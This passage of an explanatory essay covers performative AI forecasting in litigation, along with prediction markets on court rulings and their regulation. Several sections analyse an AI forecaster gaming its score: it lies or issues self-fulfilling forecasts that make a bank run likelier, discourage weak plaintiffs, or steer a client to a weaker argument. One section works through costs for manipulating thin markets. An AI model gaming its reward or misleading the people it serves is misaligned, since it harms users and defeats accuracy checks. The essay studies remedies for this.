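At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so the true chance equals the forecast. All three forecasts are honest, but they leave the bank with very different prospects.

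The expected Brier score has the same two parts as for an ordinary forecast, except that the true chance now depends on the report:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The second part is largest when the true chance is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. An ordinary forecaster can't change it, but this one can reduce it by moving the true chance closer to 0% or 100%. The table shows the results for five forecasts, calculated from the function above.

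| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that maximizes only its score will forecast a run with certainty, because that forecast scores best. The forecast is off by only 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run more than nine times as likely as the 10% forecast would have. Someone who checked only the forecast's accuracy might miss this harm.

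Requiring honesty prevents the 100% announcement but doesn't protect the bank. The Brier score is the same at 10% and 90%, so it gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer the calm outcome. Retraining doesn't reliably protect the bank either, because the result depends on whether the system's first forecast is below or above 60%. If the system starts at 50%, the true chance of a run is 47.6%, so retraining lowers the forecast, which gradually approaches 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the forecast gradually approaches 90%.

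Oesterheld and colleagues say that an AI forecaster should ideally not think about how to influence the world, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Another option is to use such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. In the bank's case, the choice between honest forecasts affects the chance of a run far more than understating one of them does. The bank would prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%, and publishing the lower number reduces the chance of a run by 80 points without a lie, because that number is accurate once published. Publishing 0% instead of 10% lowers the chance by less than two more points, and even that gain would disappear if depositors learned that the system understates the danger.

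### When one side quits or the other works harder

A lawsuit rarely has a tipping point like this, but forecasts can still affect it. Suppose that the supplier has a 30% chance of winning after a forecast of 30%, so that 30% is the honest fixed point. The supplier loses heart when it reads a lower figure. It spends less on witnesses, and its lawyer gives the case less time. For each point that the forecast falls, its chance falls by half a point:

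f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5(p − 0.3)

The expected Brier score is 0.15 + 0.2p, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0%. This improves its expected score from 0.21 to 0.15 by cutting the supplier's true chance of winning from 30% to 15%. With $100,000 at stake, the supplier's expected award falls from $30,000 to $15,000.

Now suppose that the side with the better forecast relaxes and the other side works harder, so that the supplier's chance falls by half a point for each point that the forecast rises:

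f(p) = 0.3 − 0.5(p − 0.3)

The best-scoring report is now 35%, and the true chance is 27.5%, but the score improves only from 0.21 to 0.205. The forecaster has much less to gain because any attempt to make the outcome more certain provokes pushback in the opposite direction. The best-scoring lies in the two examples also go in opposite directions, so the chain can't correct for the distortion unless it knows how both sides will react.

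A long public record would expose the first forecaster, because suppliers it gave no chance of winning would win 15% of the time. But a buyer who compared only Brier scores would prefer it to an honest rival, and so would choose the system that most discourages plaintiffs who are already weak. If those plaintiffs gave up before trial, even the record would not reveal the problem.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly forecasts affect the outcomes of lawsuits. Most of the Mexico City workers who were asked again after seeing a forecast hadn't lowered their estimates, so the effect may often be small. A forecast that a litigation funder or insurer relies on could matter more, because it may determine whether a case gets any money.

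### Why the best-scoring report is almost never honest

For two outcomes and the Brier score, any best report between 0% and 100% must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the number of points by which the true chance moves for each point in the forecast. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect at that point or the report happens to be 50%. In the example with pushback, the two sides are 0.35 − 0.275 and −0.5 × (0.35 − 0.5), and both equal 0.075.

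Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and optimal. So switching from the Brier score to another standard rule doesn't solve the problem. The theorem doesn't cover reports of exactly 0% or 100%. If a report of 100% made a bank run certain, the report would be honest and earn a perfect score.

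They also limit how large the error can be. Let L be the most that the true chance can move per point of forecast. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½| ≤ L/2

If the true chance moves by at most a tenth of a point for each point of forecast (L = 0.1), the error can't exceed 5 points. If it moves by up to half a point, as in the supplier's case, the error can reach 25 points. The best report can be even further from the fixed point. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it, or 50 points when L is a half. The supplier's forecaster reported 0% when the fixed point was 30%, which is well within this limit.

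The general version of the error bound is

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L × M/γ

Here M is the greatest steepness, and γ the least curvature, of the function that gives an honest forecaster's expected score. The formula suggests reducing the error by designing a scoring rule for which M/γ is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, the error can be made arbitrarily small by using a rule for which the function's steepness rises exponentially with the forecast p. If the steepness at p is e^(Kp), the error is at most L/K.

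To keep the supplier's forecaster within one point, K must be 50. The rule then penalises a small misreport near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%, so a system trained on it might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that penalties vary exponentially in this way under every rule with such a guarantee. The exponential rule also favours high fixed points, so in the bank example it would steer the system towards the 90% forecast. Applying it to the chance of *no* run would steer the system towards 10% instead, but someone has to know in advance which outcome is better.

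The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any given amount of influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when influence is weak, this level grows at least in proportion to L. This matters for litigation because a forecast that separates winning, losing and settling, like the one Lera and colleagues built, has three outcomes.

To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes each and calculated the best report under the Brier score. The calculation finished in time for 948 worlds. In these, the distance between the report and the true probabilities, which combines the errors on all five outcomes, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. These errors are large enough to matter, but the worlds were random linear functions, so the results are weak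 evidence of how often real forecasts would be this far off.

### How a model could learn to steer events

All these results concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence, which ordinary training doesn't directly reward. A model that learns from past lawsuits adjusts its forecasts to outcomes that have already happened, so it moves towards a stable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures also lead to or near fixed points, including a market in which each trader has little influence on the price.

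*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model could start steering events anyway. It might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect outcomes. Selection could also favor a model that steers events, without anyone intending it. Suppose a legal AI company tests several versions of its software on live cases and keeps the one with the best Brier score. If one version happens to discourage weak plaintiffs, it will tend to score best.

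### Auditing the forecaster

If the score rewards manipulation, a penalty for misreporting might offset it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, imagines an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the probability p that it privately believes. A forecaster that fails the audit pays a cost c. If the chance of being caught is the square of the misreport, and α is the number of points by which the event moves towards the forecast per point, the best report under the Brier score is

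p + α(2p − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α)

cut off at 0% and 100%. The formula holds if c is large enough to make the denominator positive.

In the supplier's case, with p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this becomes 0.3 − 0.1/c. If the audit cost equals the largest possible Brier penalty (1), the forecaster reports 20% instead of 0%. The audit cost must be at least ten times as large to bring the report within one percentage point of the true 30%. Chan proves that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, no finite audit cost removes the distortion completely unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

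In Chan's model, it works better to drop the scoring rule. The forecaster gets a flat payment whatever happens and pays a penalty only if it fails the audit, so it does best by reporting p. Its position is like that of a salaried expert who can lose money or reputation for dishonesty.

However, the audit rewards a report of p even when publishing p makes it wrong. In a second version of the model, extreme forecasts pull the event's probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. If the candidate's chance is 90% before anyone publishes a forecast, publishing 90% reduces it to about 64%, yet the flat payment with an audit still rewards that report. A forecast of about 78% would have been accurate once published, but the auditor would have treated it as a misreport.

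An auditor also needs to know the true probability, or at least what the forecaster believed. If the forecaster is a human expert, the auditor might find this in emails or working papers. Chan admits it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could apply a penalty during training, but would first need a reliable way to measure the model's internal estimate. Chan tested the idea only by calculating the best report for different probabilities and penalties, without using a trained model.

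### Forecasting each possible response

Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible reaction. For the supplier's lawsuit, the system could report a 90% chance if the chain keeps its lawyer and a 60% chance if it hires the specialist. No single number was correct when the chain reacted to any forecast above 75%, but this pair is correct whatever the chain decides. The pair is also more useful, because the chain can work out from it that the specialist would save it $30,000 on average. If the specialist charges less than that, both sides can expect the chain to hire one and can bargain on the basis of the 60% chance.

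Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reactions it lists. In that case, the chance of the outcome given each reaction doesn't depend on the forecast. They also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome in some other way, and nothing more is known about how, a correct conditional forecast isn't guaranteed to exist.

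Their example is a forecast of many Covid-19 cases, which leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Forecasting cases both with and without distancing avoids the problem. This approach is harder to apply to a lawsuit, because the 90% forecast might also discourage the chain's witnesses or change what it offers in settlement, and the system would have to list these reactions too. A bank run is harder still, because thousands of depositors react and no single person decides. The system could condition its forecast on how many of them withdraw their money, but that would be close to conditioning on the run itself. Forecasting the risk with and without a government guarantee of deposits would be more useful, although depositors would still react to both forecasts.

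Even when conditional forecasts work, they give the forecaster a new way to manipulate. Suppose the supplier's lawyer must choose between two arguments, and the AI system correctly estimates that one has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. If the system reports honestly, the supplier chooses the better argument and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports only a 20% chance for the better argument, the supplier chooses the weaker one. The system's 25% forecast for that argument is accurate, and its expected score falls to about 0.19, which is better because lower scores are better. A 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. No one discovers the lie, because the court never hears the better argument. With $100,000 at stake, the lie leaves the supplier $25,000 worse off on average.

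The numbers come from a 2010 example by Othman and Sandholm, who used a different scoring rule. They proved that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, it cannot both make a single forecaster honest and let the decision-maker always take the option it prefers. Boeken and colleagues showed more broadly that if the forecast may influence the choice of action in any way, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast even for the action that is taken.

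They suggest two repairs. In the first, the system earns a share in the decision-maker's success, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the supplier's case, it could earn 1 if the supplier wins, plus at most 0.2 for an accurate forecast. If it steered the supplier to the weaker argument, it would lose 0.25 on average and gain at most 0.2. This repair requires the decision-maker to state exactly what it wants and to know the smallest gap in value between any two options. It also gives the system the same incentive as the decision-maker to mislead an opponent.

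In the second repair, the system pays only for the error in its report, and not for the uncertainty of the event. Nobody can observe the true chance directly, but several outcomes under the same forecast and the same reaction allow an estimate. If the forecast was f and a share s of n such cases succeeded, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Individual estimates can be far off, and even negative, but they are right on average, so the system still does best by being honest. However, the method needs at least two observed outcomes, and a single bank provides only one. It would suit a company that forecasts hundreds of similar claims. If the method could be used for the bank, the system would no longer gain by announcing 100%, but the 10%, 60% and 90% forecasts would all have an expected penalty of zero, so the method wouldn't determine which one to announce. Boeken and colleagues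 tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

### Scoring rival forecasters against each other

Hudson's answer to Othman and Sandholm is to use more than one forecaster. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the first receives

s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

where s is a strictly proper score, higher being better, p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen action, and q is the true chance. Making the outcome easier to predict raises both scores by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains from it. A forecaster can get ahead only by being more accurate than its rival.

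Suppose two systems both tell the supplier that the better argument has a 20% chance. Their scores are equal, so each receives zero. If one of them switches to the true 50%, and the supplier acts on the more optimistic forecast for each argument, it will choose the better argument. The honest system then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and its rival loses the same amount. Shared lies are therefore unstable, because either system can gain by being honest. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. A further theorem shows that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

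The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If only one system has read the damaging email, its rival can't expose a lie about it. The decision-maker must also commit to a rule such as believing the more optimistic forecast, which may be hard when two systems disagree sharply. With two forecasters, it can use the average forecast instead. For actions that nobody takes, the forecasters have no positive reason to be accurate, although large lies are risky because a rival may exploit them. Hudson shows that choosing partly at random can strengthen the incentive for accuracy, and that the decision-maker need only randomise among options it would be willing to take.

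Of these researchers, only Hudson has trained models with a proposed remedy. The models were small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the decision-maker favoured the actions with the best forecasts. Networks that maximised their own scores became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score stayed accurate, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. When the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network, zero-sum training reduced manipulation faster than training that only removed the reward for it.

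None of these tests involved a language model or a real dispute. The supplier and the chain could try the method by having two independent systems forecast the result of each legal strategy and paying their developers according to relative accuracy. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making events predictable but not the reward for helping a client win, so the method would work only if the payment mattered more to the developers than pleasing either party.

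## Prediction markets on court rulings

Traders in a prediction market make money by being more accurate than one another, so a market rewards forecasters roughly as Hudson's zero-sum scoring does. The price of a contract on a case is also a public forecast, visible to both litigants, the judge and any fund deciding whether to finance the lawsuit in return for a share of the award.

### What the price means

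A contract on a ruling might pay $1 if the plaintiff wins and nothing otherwise. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who gives the plaintiff a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys. A trader who puts the chance at 50% sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, so people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of a ruling. If the ruling is a year away and traders could earn 5% interest elsewhere, a 60% chance of $1 is worth 57 cents today. The price also gives more weight to traders who bet more. And a contract has to settle as yes or no, but a court may rule partly for each side or send the case back to a lower court, so the contract may not cover everything the litigants are bargaining over.

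### From Tiresias to Kalshi and Polymarket

In *Tiresias and the Justices*, Cherry and Rogers (2006) proposed a market on Supreme Court decisions. Professors, Supreme Court lawyers, law students and journalists would take part, and the price would combine what each of them knew. Cherry and Rogers compared this to a law exam, in which no student spots every legal issue but the class as a whole usually does. They expected the forecasts to be worth money to lawyers, to guide lower courts and perhaps to influence the Supreme Court itself.

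Nobody built Tiresias. FantasySCOTUS, which began three years later, awarded points for forecasts but didn't let players trade with one another. Kalshi and Polymarket run the largest real-money markets on rulings. In September 2025 both opened contracts on whether the Supreme Court would uphold President Trump's emergency tariffs, and traders staked more than $10 million. The main briefs barely moved the price. The implied chance of a government win was about 40% on the morning of the oral argument, fell to 18% during it and then settled near 25%. This pattern fits Stiglitz's finding that the oral argument gave his model much more information than the briefs did. The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026.

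By July 2026, people could also bet on the length of opinions and on when a justice would retire, according to a letter from two members of Congress (Raskin and Johnson, 2026). But court contracts remain a small business. Sports contracts alone reached about $6 billion in December 2025, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). *FTC to Judiciary* (2026), a statement from the court-reform group Fix the Court, mentions contracts on only a handful of pending Supreme Court cases. At that rate, it would take many years to check whether prices on rulings are calibrated.

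### Whether other traders undo a manipulation

Many economists argue that rigging a prediction market's price is self-defeating. If someone buys until a contract worth 50 cents costs 60, better-informed traders can sell at 60 and expect to gain 10 cents on each contract. The manipulator loses money to them and the price falls back.

Laboratory experiments have given this argument mixed support. In 2006 Robin Hanson and colleagues gave some traders a reason to push the price in one direction. The other traders adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market price stayed as accurate as before. But in 2013 Cary Deck and colleagues found that determined, well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. The traders in such experiments are typically students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn. The sessions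 are also too short to show how long a distortion would last in a real market.

Field trials give a better idea of duration. In the largest, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a currency that could, at the time, be converted into charitable donations. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in one group of markets, pushed it down by 5 in another, and left a third group alone, so the first two groups started 10 points apart. The table compares this trial with three others.

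| Trial | Intervention | What happened to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Colin Camerer, racetrack betting, 1998 | Bets on randomly chosen horses, cancelled about 12 minutes later | The effect vanished within about 20 minutes |
| Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, US election of 2000 | 15 bets in two linked markets | Prices soon returned close to their earlier level |
| Rasooly and Rozzi, 817 markets | 5 points up or down | The 10-point gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 |
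| Rasooly and Rozzi, 110 markets in a currency convertible to dollars | 4 points up or down | The gap shrank but lasted through the week of measurement |

Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the slow recovery to traders learning from the price. Someone with no firm opinion who sees a contract rise from 50 to 55 cents may conclude that the buyer knew something. Within a week, the gap shrank by 47% if the same question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find another forecast, and by 23% if it did not. This fits their explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap shrank by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the rest. A market on an ordinary lawsuit would probably have few traders and no second forecast, so its price would be easy to manipulate.

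Rasooly and Rozzi expected to lose a little money on their manipulations in this experiment. Someone who pushes a price from 50 to 55 cents pays about 52.5 cents on average for contracts worth 50. Each push in the main experiment cost less than $2 worth of Manifold's currency, because they left out markets that would have cost more to move. Moving the price of a large contract on Kalshi would cost far more. Their small, one-off bets may also have looked more plausible than a large or repeated manipulation would.

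### When a litigant gains by losing money on a market

A litigant can afford to lose money pushing a market price away from the true probability if the false price earns it more in a settlement. Suppose a higher court is about to rule in a test case that will also decide the supplier's lawsuit against the restaurant chain, and a thinly traded market is open on that ruling. Each side has a true 50% chance of winning, and the market price and both sides' estimates start there.

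Suppose also that the market works like Manifold's. Traders deal with a program that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares. If it holds y yes shares and n no shares, the price of a yes share is n/(n + y). A buyer's money adds equally to both stocks, and the program then hands over enough yes shares to bring y × n back to its earlier value. If both stocks start at R, raising the price from 50% to p requires a stake of kR, where

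k = √(p/(1 − p)) − 1

and the expected loss on the shares is

k²R/(2(1 + k))

The table assumes that R is 10,000 and that the chain moves its own estimate by a quarter of the change in the price. Each point added to the chain's estimate still raises the settlement by $500. The last column shows how many times the supplier could repeat the push before its losses exceeded its gain, if other traders returned the price to 50% each time.

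| New price | Stake | Expected loss | Added to the settlement | Affordable pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1,055 | $50 | $625 | 12 |
| 60% | $2,247 | $206 | $1,250 | 6 |
| 70% | $5,275 | $911 | $2,500 | 2 |

The gain grows in proportion to the push, while the loss grows roughly with the square of the push. Halving the push from 10 points to 5 halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter. Without trading fees, a small enough push is therefore always profitable, however deep the market is. In a market 100 times as deep, a push to 60% would cost $20,600 on average. That is far too much for the supplier, but a company with $10 million at stake would gain $125,000 from it on the same assumptions.

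The chain can push the price the other way for the same reason, or ignore the price if it suspects that the supplier is trading. Trading to move the price works best on people who know little about the case, such as a funder comparing dozens of lawsuits.

If the contract were on the supplier's own case, the cost of the manipulation would depend on what the exchange does when a case settles without a ruling. If the exchange cancels the contract and returns everyone's money, the manipulation costs nothing. If the contract pays only when a court rules for the supplier, a supplier that still holds its shares loses its whole stake, which in every row of the table is more than it gains from the settlement.

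### What AI traders change

Automated trading is already common in some prediction markets. Rasooly and Rozzi report that bots looking for mispriced contracts did a large part of the trading on Manifold. AI systems can also look up market prices, which is why Wang and colleagues blocked the market sites in their test. But nobody seems to have measured how often legal forecasting tools repeat a market price, or whether AI traders make prices on rulings more accurate, so the rest of this section relies on argument.

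AI traders could read a new filing within seconds and correct mistakes that people would take days to notice. They could also trade in cases too small to interest a human expert. However, in Cherry and Rogers's exam example, the class knows more than its best student only because different students miss different issues. If 100 forecasters have independent errors of 10 points each, their average has an error of about 1 point. If three-quarters of the variance in their errors is shared, because they run on similar models and read the same filings, the average has an error of 8.7 points, and their many trades would add little information to the market.

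Copying the price can also weaken the correction of errors. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader whose own estimate is π sees a price p and revises the estimate to

π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight the trader gives to the price. Suppose the true chance is 50% and someone has pushed the price to 60%. A trader who believes 50% and ignores the price sees a 10-point error to profit from. With λ at 0.8, the same trader revises the estimate to 58% and sees an error of only 2 points. If trading costs 3 cents per contract, there is no profit in correcting it. A bot whose language model looks up the price before forecasting may behave like this even if its owner believes that its estimates are independent.

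The same problem can affect the settlement talks. If the chain doubts the market's 60%, it may ask its AI system for a second opinion, and the system may find the price online and repeat it. The chain would then count the same evidence twice. If this persuades it to move half as far as the price did instead of a quarter, the supplier's gain from pushing the price doubles to $2,500. The supplier's system may also give 60%, and the agreement between the two systems would make a settlement easier to reach, but the settlement would be based on a price that the supplier had paid to move.

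Market prices are often good evidence, so a system doesn't need to ignore them. It could give one forecast made without the price and another that takes it into account, and say where it found the price. The litigants could then see whether the price changed the forecast.

### Settling arbitrations at the market price

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private tribunal decide their dispute. In *The Predictive Path of Justice*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Federico Ast proposes adding a prediction market. Practising lawyers, retired judges and industry experts would read the evidence and buy "Claimant Shares" or "Respondent Shares". If claimant shares traded at 85 cents, both parties would have a neutral estimate that the claimant had an 85% chance of winning, which they could use to negotiate a settlement. If they didn't settle, the tribunal's award would decide which shares paid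 $1. Ast runs Kleros, a dispute resolution company whose technology is also used for prediction markets, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

The proposal is most persuasive for commercial disputes about how to read a contract or weigh evidence, where both sides expect to win and a full arbitration could take years. Ast thinks it is unsuited to novel points of law. The market price would come from people who lose money if they are wrong, unlike either side's lawyer. In Mexico City, even a plain statistical forecast increased same-day settlements when the worker was there to hear it. Litigation funders already study cases and bet on them, and a market would let the parties see the resulting estimate. It could also make small claims worth pursuing by giving claimants a cheap assessment first.

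The evidence for this is indirect. Ast cites Google's internal markets on product launches and the record of FantasySCOTUS, but reports no test in an arbitration.

Companies often choose arbitration because it is private, so Ast would admit only accredited legal professionals who have signed confidentiality agreements, and would record their participation on a blockchain. Each additional person who sees the evidence could still leak it, but a smaller pool means less trading. To attract enough trading, he suggests that experts train AI agents to trade for them, so one retired judge could take part in dozens of cases. He argues that AI models often reach opposite conclusions about the same case, so a market of agents would be more reliable than any one of them. That depends on how independent their errors are, and disagreement alone doesn't show independence, because models can disagree at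 random and still share a bias.

Restricting access doesn't exclude insiders either. Specialists in a field may know the arbitrators or have worked for one of the parties, and a party could ask a friendly evaluator to trade on its behalf. If both sides of a $10 million dispute settle for the amount implied by the market price, moving that price 10 points in its favor is worth $1 million to a party. In a market like Manifold's that starts at 50%, the expected loss from those trades would reach $1 million only if the program's stocks were worth about $48 million, nearly five times the sum in dispute.

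Even that assumes that the shares pay out according to a tribunal's decision. Under Ast's proposal, when a case settles, evaluators earn more for earlier and more accurate predictions. If accuracy is measured against the settlement and the parties settle at the market price, that price will count as accurate whatever it is. Evaluators could then profit by guessing where the price will end up, although Ast says there would be no reward for following the crowd. One remedy would be to take a random tenth of the disputes to a full award, pay out on those and refund the trades in the rest. The parties in that tenth would have to pay for a full arbitration, and the stakes would have to be larger to keep evaluators interested.

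### US rules in December 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges such as Kalshi. On 4 December 2026 it approved a final rule on which event contracts they may list, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), which is based on the agency's release. The CFTC had proposed the rule in June in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The final rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so it is not yet in force.

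CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the rule's two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. If it does, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, weighing benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. It must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and may take up to 90 days. According to Gayed, a contract "involves" one of these activities only if an event within the activity determines the payout. A contract on a ruling about tariffs or a cancelled order therefore seems to fall outside the list. A contract on a criminal verdict is less clear, because the verdict decides whether someone broke the law.

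Separate rules cover how people trade. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* summarises a CFTC staff advisory from February 2026, which confirms that the agency can act against fraud, manipulation and the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A law clerk who uses a draft opinion to bet, or a lawyer who uses a client's secrets, would break the rule on confidential information. But the supplier's damaging email is its own secret. Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* explains that, under the similar rule for shares, trading on inside information is illegal only if it breaches a duty. The supplier might therefore be free to trade on what the email says, though not to trade to create a false price.

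Exchanges can be stricter than the law. Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, for trading on contracts tied to his own campaign. He sued for $15 million, and on 30 November Kalshi asked the court to dismiss the case (Curcio, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*). From 29 January 2027, a new rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This will make it easier for them to catch litigants who bet on their own cases.

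A ban on such bets would also stop litigants from using the market as insurance. If the supplier buys 100,000 contracts at 50 cents that pay $1 each if the chain wins, it ends up with $50,000 whatever the court decides, before legal costs. But it has no financial reason to win, and with a few more contracts it would make more by losing than by winning. The CFTC has asked the public how to treat events that one person or a few people control, a question that Dechert also covers. That question applies to a litigant who can lose on purpose as well as to the judge who decides the case.

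The rules for judges and their staff are less settled. Raskin and Johnson asked the federal judiciary to ban both groups from prediction markets altogether. Justices Barrett and Kagan told a Senate hearing in July that the Supreme Court would review its codes of conduct. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) accepted that the existing codes may already cover insider trading, but objected that they do not rule out other bets that could create conflicts of interest. In *Arizona's Judicial Branch, Its Codes of Conduct and Prediction Markets*, Chief Justice Timmer (2026) told the state's courts that their codes have long prohibited profiting from nonpublic information.

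Federal approval may not be enough to keep these markets open. Several states regard some event contracts as illegal gambling, while the CFTC proposed in October to write its claim of exclusive jurisdiction into its rules (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). Federal appeals courts have split on whether the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive. Joe Grundfest, a former securities regulator, predicts in Stanford Law School's November 2026 podcast *Prediction Markets* that the Supreme Court will take up the question.

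## How courts and the law respond to being predicted

Legal forecasts depend on past rulings and affect which rulings courts make next. A lawyer who sees a low forecast may turn a client away, and a forecast that both sides accept may lead them to settle. Either way, no judge decides the case, and the next forecasting model has one fewer ruling to learn from. Charlotte Alexander warns in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* that the law could become *endogenous* in this way, with its past results determining which new cases reach the courts.

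### How a model can miss a change in the law

Suppose that 100 suppliers a year sue over a kind of cancelled order that their contracts don't mention. Each claim is for $100,000, and a trial costs each side $15,000. Suppliers won 75 of the last 500 rulings, so a model that forecasts from those rulings gives each new claim a 15% chance of winning. At 15%, a supplier gains nothing on average by going to trial, and lawyers turn down any claim with a forecast below 20%. Then judges become more sympathetic to suppliers, and the true chance of winning rises to 40%.

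If suppliers kept suing, new rulings would correct the forecast. After a year, 100 new rulings with 40 wins would have replaced 100 old ones with 15 wins, raising the forecast to 20%, and after five years it would reach 40%. But if all the suppliers heed the forecast and don't sue, there are no new rulings, and it stays at 15%. Every year, 100 suppliers give up claims worth $25,000 each after legal costs.

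Researchers can check the model's forecasts only against cases that courts decide, so its calibration record would not expose the mistake. The forecast prevents the court decision that would have proved it wrong, whereas a false forecast of a bank run at least produces an outcome to compare it with.

A model that mainly counts wins is the most vulnerable. Lera and colleagues' model comes close to doing that, since its most influential inputs were win rates in similar earlier cases. A language model given judges' reasoning might detect the change in rulings on related questions. A single decision by a higher court could also correct the forecast immediately, but only if somebody brought the case.

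Alexander's example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins she had conceived by artificial insemination while they were together. The statute referred to a mother and a father, and no California court had ruled on such a case. The court reasoned by analogy from earlier cases about other unusual families and ordered Elisa to pay. Alexander doubts that software could have followed those analogies, and thinks Emily's claim would have received a very low score. Today's language models are much better at analogies than the tools she had in mind. But even an excellent forecaster might honestly have given Emily a low chance, and a lawyer paid only for winning might then have declined the case.

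Lawyers were making such choices before they had forecasting software. Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers had become pessimistic about discrimination claims and moved to wage claims, which were easier to prove. As a result, some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Alexander knew of no study of whether software had strengthened this tendency, and she points out that software could instead weaken it, because a firm with a reliable supply of safe cases can take some risky ones. Software might also help lawyers find neglected kinds of claims. Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer, discovered by accident that his clients were owed overtime pay, and built one of the busiest wage practices in the country.

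### Whether the law would stop developing

Courts adapt old rules when people bring them new situations, and they explain their reasons in public. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2021) fear that prediction will cause the law to lose this capacity, and that the legal system will lose legitimacy even if every forecast is accurate.

Stiglitz illustrates the danger with *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The Court had allowed "separate but equal" facilities in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and had avoided reconsidering that rule in the years before *Brown*. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, doubted that a majority was ready to overturn the rule. A model trained on the Court's record would probably have forecast that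 the families would lose.

But Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, and Stiglitz concludes that forecasts would slow such cases but not end them. In the suppliers' example, the model's forecast would take ten years to reach 20% if ten suppliers a year ignored it and sued, compared with one year if all 100 sued.

Low forecasts are probably least likely to discourage landmark cases, because the people who bring them want more than one award. Suppose an association represents 50 suppliers, each with the same $100,000 claim, and a test case would decide all of them. At a 15% chance of winning, the test case is worth $750,000 to them, far more than it costs. A single supplier's claim would be worth only $15,000, too little to justify suing. Stiglitz thinks most legal change comes from ordinary cases in which a court distinguishes an earlier ruling, and these are the cases that a low forecast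 would discourage.

Defendants can interfere with test cases too. Engstrom and Engstrom, in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, list the ability to "play for rules" among the advantages of parties that are often in court. A restaurant chain facing 50 similar claims from suppliers could use forecasts to find the one most likely to set a bad precedent for the chain, then settle it by paying that supplier well over what the claim is worth.

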